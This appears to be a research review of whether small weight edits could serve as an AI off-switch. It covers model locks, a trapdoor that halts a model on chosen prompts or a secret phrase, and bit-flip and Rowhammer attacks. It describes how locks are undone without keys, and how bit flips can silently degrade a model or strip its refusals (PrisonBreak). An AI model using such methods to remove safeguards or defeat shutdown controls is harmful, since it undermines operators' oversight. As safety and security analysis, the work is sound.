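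A single bit flip often fails to collapse a model, even when the bit is chosen deliberately. Wang and colleagues tested 960 single flips on three models, using five published methods to choose the bits. About 80% left perplexity below 100, and only 14% raised it to 1,000 or more. Most of the methods were designed to find groups of bits to flip together, so the low success rate is not surprising. Of the 320 flips tested on each model, 69 raised perplexity to at least 1,000 in Llama-2-7B and 58 in Mistral-7B, but only 3 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suspect that Gemma has less extreme activations, though they have not tested this.

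## The case for a switch: weights locked with a secret key

A model lock disables a model by changing its weights before any copy leaves the owner, who keeps a secret key that records how to change them back. Every copy stays disabled until someone with the key restores the weights. This includes stolen copies that the owner can't reach or doesn't know about.

Such a lock needs little storage or computation because models are sensitive to small changes. If changing a few dozen weights can disable a model, the key can be a list of a few dozen positions and numbers, which an authorised user can apply almost instantly.

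The four main locks (AdvParams, NNSplitter, ADALOC and LLA) were designed to prevent theft. Their papers treat a trained model as expensive property, and the adversary as someone who wants to use or sell it without permission. None is intended for shutting down a dangerous model, so the idea that they could serve as off-switches is an inference. The field is also small. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, describes locks and similar safeguards as much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft.

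### Locking a model with a few dozen weights

The first clear example is from Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*. They wanted to avoid the cost of encrypting every weight, so they looked for the few that do the most damage when changed. They ran 300 training images through an image classifier and computed how strongly its error responded to each weight in one layer. Then they took the most influential weight and moved it in the direction that increased the error:

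change = 0.07 × (sign of the response) × (largest weight in the layer − smallest weight)

In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, each step moves a weight by 0.14. The researchers repeated this, one weight at a time, until the error passed a set level. For two of their three networks, that level corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 6 in a million, so the locked networks were confidently wrong. They also capped the altered weights to keep them within the layer's normal range, which was meant to make them hard to spot. The key lists the position of each altered weight and the amount added, and subtracting those amounts restores the model.

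The table gives the results, with accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how much of it attackers recovered without the key.

| Network and images | Weights changed | Intact | Locked | After fine-tuning | After informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 23 of 329,677 | 91.01 | 10.36 | 51.14 | 56.28 |
| ResNet, animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 47 of 850,864 | 92.02 | 10.86 | 43.80 | 62.03 |
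| AlexNet, road signs (GTSRB) | 48 of 23,398,080 | 94.85 | 6.94 | 61.66 | 63.92 |

Random guessing would score 10% on the first two sets of images, so the networks tested on them lost essentially all their ability. The paper's two most striking figures, 23 weights and 0.000205% of the model, come from different networks. The 23 weights are about 0.007% of a very small network, while the 0.000205% is 48 weights in the largest.

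The effect depended heavily on which layer was altered. In AlexNet, changes to the first layer alone cut accuracy to 12.64%, while changes to any one of the other seven layers hardly reduced it. Language models show a similar pattern, with most of their super weights in early layers.

Xue and colleagues tested the lock against three attacks. In the first, the attacker fine-tuned the locked network on a tenth of the test images for 100 passes. This restored accuracy to between 44% and 62%, and the scores were still rising when the experiment ended, with DenseNet gaining seven points in the last ten passes. In the second, the attacker pruned the network, deleting its smallest weights in the hope of removing the altered ones. Accuracy never rose above about 17.6%, but pruning was unlikely to help, because the altered weights are not especially small. In the third, the attacker, who knew the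 method but not the key, repeated the search for influential weights and subtracted the likely changes. Accuracy rose to between 56% and 64%.

The paper's introduction gives 17.64% as the accuracy left after all three attacks, but that figure fits only the pruning test. In AlexNet, the informed attacker undid about 65% of the damage:

(63.92 − 6.94) / (94.85 − 6.94) ≈ 0.65

Xue and colleagues still call the lock robust, which is defensible if the aim is to keep a thief from profiting from the model, since few customers would pay for a road-sign reader that is wrong a third of the time. But the results are discouraging for an off-switch, because the disabled model recovered most of its ability without the key.

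### Hiding the changes and the key

In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) made the altered weights harder to find and moved the key into a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory other programs cannot read. That memory is only about 10 megabytes on the devices they had in mind, so the key had to be small.

To keep the key small, the method altered only weights whose original values were almost the same. In one network, all of these values were within 0.0001 of −0.0007. The key can therefore store one number for all the original values, plus a list of positions, so a lock on 300 weights needs 301 numbers instead of 600. A search program picked the groups of weights to alter, and an optimiser chose new values that raised the error while staying within the network's normal range.

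The damage comes from making these weights large. Deleting them would do little harm, because their original values are so close to zero. Removing a super weight, by contrast, makes a model collapse. NNSplitter is more like the bit flips that turn a small weight into one of the largest in its matrix.

Zhou and colleagues locked nine image classifiers with between 0.28 million and 28 million weights. Changing between 96 and 876 weights in each cut accuracy to near chance, which was 10% to 11% on tests with ten categories and about 1% on tests with a hundred. With the key, each classifier scored within 0.01 points of its original accuracy. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy by only 1 to 23 points, so the choice of weights accounted for most of the effect.

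They then tried to repair the locked networks. Cutting off the most extreme weight values brought accuracy back to less than 50%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% when intact. When they put all the changes in the first layer, the networks still collapsed, but fine-tuning repaired them far more easily. The researchers concluded that a lock in the first layer offers no resistance. This suggests that editing one weight may not disable a model permanently, though language models may behave differently.

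Zhou and colleagues don't consider attacks on the protected hardware. They also exclude attackers with plenty of training data, reasoning that they could train their own model and would have little reason to steal one. That makes sense for theft, where a lock succeeds if breaking it costs more than building a competing model. But an off-switch might also have to withstand someone who wants a particular disabled model back and is willing to pay more than that to restore it.

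### Keeping the lock through later training

Many companies fine-tune their models regularly, and each update changes the weights around the lock. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a lock that removes a network's most influential channels (*CORELOCKER*, 2024), then tested how well such locks survive new training (*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, 2025). They are not the group that studied single bit flips. They trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, on handwritten digits and then locked it. Next, they fine-tuned the locked network on three new sets of images and measured its accuracy without the key, in percent.

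| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19 | 91.80 | 87.01 |
| NNSplitter | 90.29 | 93.40 | 86.20 |
| CoreLocker | 81.71 | 80.07 | 76.26 |
| ADALOC | 10.01 | 10.00 | 1.02 |

With the key, accuracy was between 87% and 94% in every case, so fine-tuning had almost erased the AdvParams and NNSplitter locks.

ADALOC, the new design, uses a much larger key. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by the total size of their weights, takes the top 5% as the key and sets their weights to zero in the locked model. When the owner later updates the model, training changes only the weights in the key, so the owner can send customers a new key without sending a new model. This restriction lowers scores on some tasks. On a test of judging the mood of tweets, one language model scored 66.2% with key-only training, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

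The table makes ADALOC look better than it should, because ADALOC's row measures something different. In the tests of the three older locks, training could change any weight, so the network could learn the new task despite the damage. In ADALOC's test, training changed only the key, which the researchers then removed. An outsider would not limit training to the key, so Wang and colleagues tested that kind of attacker separately, with up to 20% of the relevant data. The attacker's highest accuracy on the three sets of images, in the table's order, was 28.3%, 26.6% and 6.1%. That is better protection than NNSplitter gave against an attacker with half as much data, but nobody has tested ADALOC against an attacker with all of it.

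The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Removing the largest 5% of weights from each of L layers multiplies the main term in a bound on how much the output varies by at most

(1 − 0.05)^L

which is about 0.0004 for 152 layers. A network whose output barely varies can't tell one input from another. But the proof assumes a plain network with random weights, and shrinking every output by the same factor would not change which answer scores highest. The experiments are better evidence. So is the fact that attackers recovered so little by fine-tuning, compared with the estimate the paper cites that a supercomputer might need millions of years to work out the missing weights. An attacker only needs weights that work, and they don't have to be the original ones.

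Wang and colleagues tested ADALOC on image and language models. Without the key, an image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, and BERT, an older language model, fell from 87.2% to 25.3% on sorting news stories into four topics. All the models they tested sort inputs into categories rather than write text. The researchers also don't account for attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key or break into the hardware that stores it.

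ADALOC held up best of these locks, but it is too large to count as a tiny weight edit. In a language model with 8 billion weights, 5% would be 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at 16 bits each. The earlier locks changed very little, but retraining removed them.

### Tying a language model to a chip

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, describe their design as the first complete lock for large generative models. It makes direct use of the outliers behind the super-weight effect, and the paper cites that research. Li and colleagues find the first block of the model in which outliers appear, then score each neuron in its feed-forward part:

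score = average activation × total size of the weights linking the neuron to the outliers

A neuron scores highly when a large activation is multiplied by a large weight, the same product that creates a super activation. The method protects between 256 and 8,192 of the highest-scoring neurons by rewriting the weights so that the model works only if the neurons' values reach the down projection in a secret order. An extra circuit in the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, puts the values in that order, and the key stays inside the chip.

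Shuffling alone would leave a weakness, because only a few of the protected neurons matter much and an attacker could concentrate on finding the right places for those. To prevent this, the researchers mix the values together before shuffling, which spreads each outlier evenly over all the protected neurons. In an invented example, a single value of 400 spread over 256 neurons becomes 256 values of size 25.

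The key for 2,048 neurons is 7,168 bits, less than a kilobyte, and using it adds under 0.1% to the model's arithmetic. The edit is much larger than the key because the mixing rewrites every weight that leads out of a protected neuron, more than 8 million weights in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

Li and colleagues tested four Minitron models with about 4 billion to 8 billion weights, which originally scored between 54.6% and 65.2% on MMLU. They report that wrong keys made all four models unusable at every key size, though they show those scores only in a chart. An older lock that picks neurons by fixed position caused only slight damage in most cases. LLA also did little damage when the researchers chose the block or the neurons without regard to outliers. Among studies of locks, this is the best evidence that people can disable a language model by deliberately exploiting its outliers.

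The tests against attackers are less convincing. In the strongest one, the attacker could see all the weights and query a working copy of the model. The attack returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original places when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. But each attack was limited to two hours on a single workstation, which a determined organisation could easily exceed. Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning a model with the wrong key could cost more than training a new one, but report no experiment to support this. They acknowledge that someone with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked block, since the lock leaves the rest of the model intact.

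The LLA paper assumes that nobody can read the key from the chip or run an unauthorised model on a chip that has a key. It also says the lock is less effective on very small models, which lack prominent outliers. LLA needs accelerators with the extra circuit, so it could not protect a model that has to run on existing chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, 2024) also aims to make a model much less useful on unauthorised machines.

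Some related designs keep a small part of the computation in protected hardware and disguise the weights that the customer's ordinary chips use. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several of these designs share a weakness when the owner built the protected model from a public one. They did not test the four locks described here, but many companies build their products on open-weight models, so the question of whether a lock has the same weakness arises for any lock.

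### Locking only some abilities

A few designs do have a safety purpose. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts the neurons that matter most for particular tasks, so that different users can unlock different parts of a language model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing a model that works normally for everyone but has extra abilities that only key holders can use. The secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. The owner has to train the model for this rearrangement from the beginning, because rearranging the weights of an ordinary model ruins it.

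The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, which it recalled perfectly with the key and not at all without it. When an attacker fine-tuned the public version on half the biographies, that version still recalled none of the others. Knowing 85% of the key was almost as useless as knowing 5%.

The advantage of this kind of lock as an off-switch is that the owner could withhold a dangerous ability without disabling the whole model. But the biographies are an easy case because an attacker can't find invented facts anywhere else. A model can relearn a skill such as writing malicious software from other data. El Feghali and colleagues say their tests do not cover every attack on the weights and that they have no proof of security. Their models are also far smaller than the ones that worry safety researchers most.

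### Withholding a key and taking one back

A lock keeps out people who never had the key, but revocation, which means stopping someone who already has it, is much harder. Once a customer subtracts the changes listed in an AdvParams key, they have an ordinary working model that they can save and copy. Nothing the owner later does to the key will affect those copies. Encrypting whole model files, as in *CryptoTensors* (2025), has the same problem if users can save the decrypted weights.

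Protected hardware can avoid this problem. With NNSplitter, the ordinary memory of a customer's device holds only the spoiled weights, and the protected hardware corrects the errors they cause, layer by layer. The customer gets correct answers without ever having a copyable version of the complete model. If the hardware stopped using the key, the model would stop working. LLA could work in a similar way, because its key never leaves the chip.

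None of the four papers demonstrates that last step. Wang and colleagues list key revocation as future work. In LLA, a chip with the key acts as a licence for all the owner's current and future services, which suits a paying customer but is the opposite of what an off-switch requires. To revoke a key, the owner would have to reach the chip, or the chip would have to erase the key itself. Either way, the hardware would stop the authorised copy, and the lock would only make weights copied from it useless elsewhere.

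An operator could lock a model running on its own machines at any time by writing the altered values into it. Nobody has tested this as an emergency measure, and the operator would still have to reach every running copy. But unlike deleting the files, locking would be easy to reverse, so an operator might be more willing to do it on suspicion alone. The operator could also keep all its backups locked, so that a stolen one wouldn't work.

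The lock is then secure only while the key stays secret, and a small key is easy to leak. The AlexNet key contains only 48 positions and the amounts to subtract, which would fit on a sheet of paper. Anyone who obtained it could unlock every copy the owner had locked the same way.

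## The case for a switch: weights that halt the model on chosen inputs

Unlike a lock, a trapdoor leaves the model usable by everyone until it receives a kind of input that the owner chose in advance. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) suggested hiding such triggers inside a network as a subject for future work. The closest published design to a built-in off-switch is Self-Destruct, which Katz and colleagues at Tel Aviv University presented at a conference in March 2026. (Despite the similar name, it is a different design from *Self-Destructive Language Models*, which concerns harmful fine-tuning.)

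Self-Destruct is mainly meant to stop a chat model from answering harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. It also includes a version that halts on a secret phrase, which is closer to an off-switch.

### How one attention head causes an overflow

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which score the relevance of tokens to one another separately. A head multiplies each token's vector by two matrices of weights to get a query and a key. It then scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

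score = (query · key) / √n

Self-Destruct changes the query and key weights of a single attention head. In Llama-3.2-1B, one head has about 260,000 of these weights, or 0.02% of the model, so the edit is small but changes far more than one weight.

To design the change, Katz and colleagues ran 260 harmful and 500 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations. They looked for patterns that appeared only with the harmful prompts and altered the weights to amplify them. The change should make the head's queries and keys enormous on harmful prompts while barely affecting them on ordinary ones.

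The overflow happens when the head multiplies the query and the key, so neither has to exceed the BF16 limit on its own. Suppose a harmful prompt produces a query and a key that each have a length of 2 × 10^19 and point the same way. Their product is 4 × 10^38, which exceeds the limit of about 3.39 × 10^38 and becomes infinity. When the head converts its scores into shares of attention, it subtracts the largest score from every score, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. The invalid result then spreads to the output, usually before the model has written anything.

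A weaker response has far less effect. If a prompt makes the query and key only a tenth as long, their product is a hundredth as large, or 4 × 10^36, which still fits in BF16. A score that size makes the head give all its attention to one token, but the shares still add up to 1 and the model's other heads work as before. This is why the researchers placed the trapdoor in attention. The trapdoor also adds no computation when the model runs, since the altered weights replace the old ones.

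The trapdoor may still respond to harmless prompts that the researchers did not use in designing it. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries. If each of the 500 harmless prompts supplied one vector, they could rule out at most 500 independent directions, leaving at least 1,548 untested. The vector from a new harmless prompt could easily lie partly along a direction that the trapdoor amplifies. The researchers therefore had to set the amplification strength by trial, so that harmful prompts caused an overflow and ordinary ones did not.

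### False halts and missed halts

Katz and colleagues tested ten models from five families (Falcon3, Llama 3.2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2), with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They tuned each trapdoor to get the highest difference score on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

difference score = share of targeted prompts halted − share of ordinary prompts halted

A perfect trapdoor would score 1. All ten models scored above 0.97, and most of those with at least 7 billion weights reached 0.99. A score of 0.97 could mean that the trapdoor halted the model on all 100 harmful prompts and 3 of the 100 ordinary ones, or on 97 harmful prompts and no ordinary ones.

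Three false halts per 100 prompts would be a serious problem in a busy service. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the trapdoor would correctly halt 100 and wrongly halt about 3,000, so 97% of the halts would be mistakes.

Even 0.97 is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on these same prompts. They then tested the models on eight other sets of prompts, four designed to draw out harmful or forbidden output and four made up of ordinary questions about science, everyday tasks and social situations. They also tested several other defences for comparison. One rejects prompts that look like gibberish, and another, SmoothLLM, makes small random changes to the prompt to expose an attack. Two more use the model itself to check whether the prompt or its own answer is harmful. The comparison omits some strong alternatives,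 because the researchers left out defences that use a second model as a guard.

The table gives averages in percent. The last column is the change in accuracy on the ordinary questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no added defence | With trapdoor | With best other defence | Ordinary questions halted or refused, with trapdoor | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
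| Falcon3-3B | 13.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 | +17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 20.8 | +3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 2.0 | 22.3 | 7.5 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 | 4.3 | 19.8 | 12.8 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 | +1.2 |
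| Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

Across all ten models, the trapdoor cut the average success rate of attacks from 20.5% to 5.6%. The best single alternative, in which the model judges its own answer, cut it to 12.7%. The trapdoor is a good defence by this measure, though not quite as good as the paper's text suggests. According to the text, it had the lowest attack success on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, but in the detailed results another defence also did better on Falcon3-7B, and one tied with it on Gemma-2-9B. The defences ranked in a similar order with a second judging model, Gemma-3-27B.

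The false halts are more worrying. With the trapdoor, the models halted on or refused about 6% of the ordinary questions, compared with 0.6% without it. Llama-3.2-3B did so on 36 of 100 questions about everyday physical tasks, although its difference score implied at most 3 false halts per 100. Of the 238 halts and refusals across all the models, 177 came from the two sets about everyday tasks and social situations, and 61 from the two science sets. Questions about people and practical tasks may have more in common with the harmful prompts. An owner would have to test a trapdoor on the questions its own customers ask.

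The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Without the trapdoor, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1% on a test with two choices per question, where guessing would score 50%, so the scoring must have rejected nearly all its answers. Falcon3-7B's score on one science test rose from 42% to 86% with the trapdoor. The trapdoor is unlikely to have taught it any science, but may have changed how it phrased its answers. The losses are easier to explain. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13 points on the everyday-tasks test, where it halted on or refused 19 of 100 questions, so false halts could account for the whole loss.

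The halt in these tests is temporary. It doesn't change the weights, so the model can answer the next ordinary prompt, although someone may have to restart the program if the error crashed it. The researchers ran only one prompt at a time, whereas a commercial server usually handles many users' prompts together, so the experiments don't show whether one user's halt would interrupt the others.

### Halting on a secret phrase

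For the passcode version, Katz and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with ordinary instructions that ended in a chosen phrase. The trapdoor halted the model when the phrase appeared, whatever the rest of the prompt was about. They intended this as a fingerprint, so that an owner who suspected a website of running a stolen copy could send the phrase and see whether the model failed.

With a readable phrase such as "CRASH THE SYSTEM" as the trigger, the two small models tested, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, had difference scores of 1 and 0.97. With random strings of 12 to 20 characters, Gemma still scored nearly 1 and Qwen scored 0.95. A score of 0.95 could mean up to five false halts per 100 ordinary prompts, or up to five failures to halt per 100 uses of the trigger.

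The same idea could work as a limited off-switch. An owner can't edit a stolen copy, but may be able to send it the trigger phrase if the thief offers the model to the public. Each halt would stop only one response, though, so the owner would have to keep sending the phrase, and the thief could filter it out before it reached the model. The owner also couldn't send the phrase to a copy that runs in private.

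The trapdoor responds to a pattern of activations, which phrases similar to the chosen one might also produce. If it required an exact match, as a login page does for a password, nobody could guess a string of 12 letters and digits, because there are about 3 × 10^21 possibilities. The researchers report no tests of similar phrases.

Commercial services can do something similar without changing the weights. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documentation gave developers a phrase that made the company's service return a refusal, so they could test how their programs would respond. The November 2026 version of the page no longer lists the phrase. Because the phrase worked through Anthropic's service, it would not help with a stolen copy of the weights.

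In another variation, the researchers set the trapdoor to halt on questions from a test of social bias. It scored a perfect 1 on held-out questions from the same test. They describe this as complete suppression of biased responses, but the trapdoor may have responded to the test's distinctive style of question rather than to bias. Testing it on a separate set of biased questions with different wording would help settle this.

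### Why nobody could train the altered models

Katz and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, which largely undid the small locks on image classifiers, would remove the trapdoor. They fine-tuned the model on general instructions, harmful prompts and harmless prompts, and varied the training method, the number of examples per step and the type of graphics processor. Every attempt failed at the first training step, even when the data contained nothing that would set off the trapdoor in normal use.

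Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

An invalid gradient makes the new weight invalid too. In these experiments, every batch of data produced invalid gradients. The researchers suspect that the trapdoor's very large numbers caused this, which is plausible because training multiplies many quantities together as it works backwards through the layers. Even if the numbers stay within the format's limits while the model reads an ordinary prompt, they can exceed them during this backward pass. Clipping, a common remedy, shrinks large gradients to a set maximum, but it cannot make an invalid number valid. Training still failed when the researchers tried it.

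This protection also stops people with good reasons to train the model. A hospital could not adapt it to medical records, and a software company could not train it on its own code. Even the owner could not correct a fault by training the altered model further. The owner would have to train a clean copy, then build and test a new trapdoor for it. Many companies choose open-weight models so they can fine-tune them, and for those companies the restriction could outweigh the safety benefit.

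Invalid gradients also block some attempts to trick the model. One well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It failed on Llama 3.2 with the trapdoor. Strings that the researchers had developed on an unaltered copy also failed, although the paper does not report how many they tried. Attacks that need no gradients still worked sometimes. In one of the four attack sets, prompts written by a second language model succeeded against nine of the ten protected models, up to 13% of the time.

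### Limits in formats, software and newer designs

The trapdoor depends on how a model stores and computes its numbers. Katz and colleagues tested only BF16. They expect 32-bit models to behave similarly because the two formats have nearly the same upper limit. Float16 can't hold a number above 65,504, which is far below the values the trapdoor relies on, so ordinary prompts might overflow too. In quantized models, rounding and shared scales could weaken the trapdoor or damage the normal weights around it.

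Many recent models use smaller formats. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists many that their developers released in 8-bit or 4-bit floating point. The largest version of DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion weights in a mixture of the two, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the trapdoor experiments. Some software converts such weights back to 16 bits before computing attention. A trapdoor might still work in that case, but someone would have to test it.

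A change in the design of attention may be a bigger obstacle. *ViT-5* (2026) notes that newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize their queries and keys before multiplying them. The trapdoor experiments used the previous generation, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. *IMU-1* (2026) explains that normalization bounds the scores, however large the vectors were before. If a query and a key have 128 entries each, their product after normalization cannot exceed 128, apart from a learned scaling factor. The published trapdoor relies on that product overflowing, which happens at around 10^38, so it would probably need a new design to work in these models.

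Depending on the settings, an overflow in PyTorch may produce repeated symbols instead of stopping the program. The researchers say TensorFlow, another software library, often stops but sometimes passes the invalid numbers along. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has one option to check its output for invalid numbers and another to raise an error when it finds them, but both are off by default. An owner who needed the program to stop would have to ensure that whoever ran the model used the right settings, which is impossible with a stolen copy.

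A model can also repeat symbols by accident. In *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug*, viplismism (2026) traced a model's endless exclamation marks to a numerical fault in vLLM. An operator who saw the same output from a trapdoor might mistake it for a bug and try to fix it.

The paper is inconsistent about hardware. In the limitations section, the researchers say they did not evaluate the trapdoor across different hardware, but in an appendix they report identical behaviour on six types of NVIDIA processor and on Apple's chips. If the appendix is right, the type of chip matters less than the number format and software settings.

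Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that users may regard a hidden trigger as a backdoor, which others could misuse. Anyone who has the weights and knows about the trapdoor can find and undo the change fairly easily. The researchers suggest spreading triggers across several layers to make this harder, but have not tested it.

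## The case against a switch: fragile weights are a defect others can exploit

Katz and colleagues' concern that others could misuse a hidden trigger applies equally to weights that are fragile by accident. If one change disables the model, anyone who can cause that change can disable it, not just the owner. Hardware-security researchers see a model that one changed bit can ruin as having a fault that should be fixed. *One Bit-flip Away from Collapse* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reviews accidental and deliberate flips together and treats both as safety and security problems.

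The size of language models makes the fault harder to avoid. Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?* that a large model does not fit in the memory on the processor chip, so most of its weights have to sit in separate memory chips, where outsiders may be able to flip bits.

### Flipping bits in someone else's memory

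These memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. When a program reads one row repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from cells in the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This fault, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data without permission. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computers for more than a decade, but graphics processors, which run most AI models, seemed harder to attack.

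In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused the first such flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight flips in the four banks, or sections, of memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1%. The attacker needed only ordinary user access, but had to share the card with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do. The attack also worked only with error correction, a protection that many cards offer, turned off.

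The researchers told NVIDIA about their findings in January 2025. That July, the company urged customers to turn on error correction and said the risk varies with the memory, the platform and its settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, including the A100, a server processor with a different type of memory.

A second group, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes an attack in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flips a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and takes a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They call the attack remote, but the attacker must already have at least a low-privilege login on the victim's machine. The hardware test used one small model, with 1.5 billion weights stored in about 4 bits each.

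Several details make this result hard to assess. Yan and colleagues give the success rate as both 100% and 96% to 98%. In their table of average results, accuracy reached zero only after flips in the file's header or metadata, which the software uses to read the weights. Flips in the weights themselves left accuracy between 18% and 38%. They also give the attack's rate as 464 times per second, but GPUHammer opened memory rows roughly 20 million times per second, so their figure must count something else. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its timing.

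### Damage that nobody notices

Users soon notice a collapsed model because it writes gibberish. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for bit flips that would make a model's answers wrong but leave its prose fluent. Fifty flips in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. With the *AttentionBreaker* method, the rating fell to 0.

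A rating of 66 for an undamaged model is surprisingly low, so the scale is probably rough, but the difference between 61 and 0 is hard to dispute. The practical threat is less certain because Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights and can flip any bit. They had in mind phones and other small devices, which often lack error correction. Fifty flips in exact places would still be hard to achieve in real memory, where only some cells are weak enough to flip.

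Bit flips can also remove a model's safeguards. In PrisonBreak, an earlier attack summarised by Xu and colleagues, three flips reduced Llama-2-7B's refusals by 86% while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks. *TFL* (2026) presents an attack designed to control specific outputs, which most earlier attacks on language models could not do. For anyone who wants an off-switch, these attacks are more troubling than ones that make a model collapse. The sensitivity to a few bits that might help an owner stop a dangerous model could also help an intruder remove a safe model's protections and leave it running.

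### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. NVIDIA does not publish the design it uses, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor* how it works on the A6000. Each block of 16 bytes, enough for eight BF16 weights, has one byte of check bits. The hardware can correct any single flipped bit in a block and detect any two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, and the hardware then "corrects" the wrong bit and reports no problem.

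Error correction stores check bits that use 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and Lin and colleagues found that it can slow AI models by up to 10%. Some cloud services let customers turn it off.

Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *FlipLLM*, suggest using their search for critical bits to decide where protection is most worthwhile. Five flips cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69.9% to about 0.2%, but with error correction on those bits it stayed at 69.8%. This was an easy test because they protected the same bits they flipped, and a real attacker could choose others. For some models, Guo and colleagues found that more than half of their 100 candidate bits could each cause a collapse on its own. Selective protection therefore works only if defenders can identify nearly all the dangerous bits, and different searches find them in different places. Khalil and Hoque found them mainly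 in attention and normalization weights, whereas super weights are in down projections.

Until 2026, error correction stopped all known Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards. GPUThor, published that August, causes far more bit flips than earlier attacks. GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The table shows what Lin and colleagues found in four banks of memory on each of four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off.

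| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The researchers then turned on error correction in the A6000, the only card where they could. Over four banks, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the researchers' figure for cloud machines, an attacker could keep the card out of action about 23% of the time.

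The researchers also took full control of the host computer with error correction on. (The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes this to all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.)

GPUThor suggests that fragile weights are a smaller part of the problem. An attacker who only wants to halt a service can crash the GPU without knowing anything about the model, and one who controls the host computer can delete or rewrite all the weights. Fragility matters most to an attacker who can flip a few bits but has no better access to the weights. Error correction makes this attack much harder, because a single flip in a super weight would have no effect. To change the weight unnoticed, the attacker would need at least three flips in the same small block of memory, which GPUThor reports only once in about four days of hammering.

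In new guidance issued on 21 August, NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence, according to a summary from OSG (2026), a group that shares computing power for research. NVIDIA also advises customers to restrict the card's access to the host computer's memory, watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where security matters most. No software update can fully remove the fault, because it lies in the memory hardware. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the stacked memory common in AI servers, so the evidence does not yet cover the machines that run most of the largest models.

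### Checking the weights and spreading the sensitivity

Error correction doesn't catch a wrong value that a program writes deliberately, because the hardware computes new check bits for it. An integrity check can catch this by comparing the weights with a record made in advance. Checking the file before loading it isn't enough, because Yan and colleagues flip bits in memory without changing the file.

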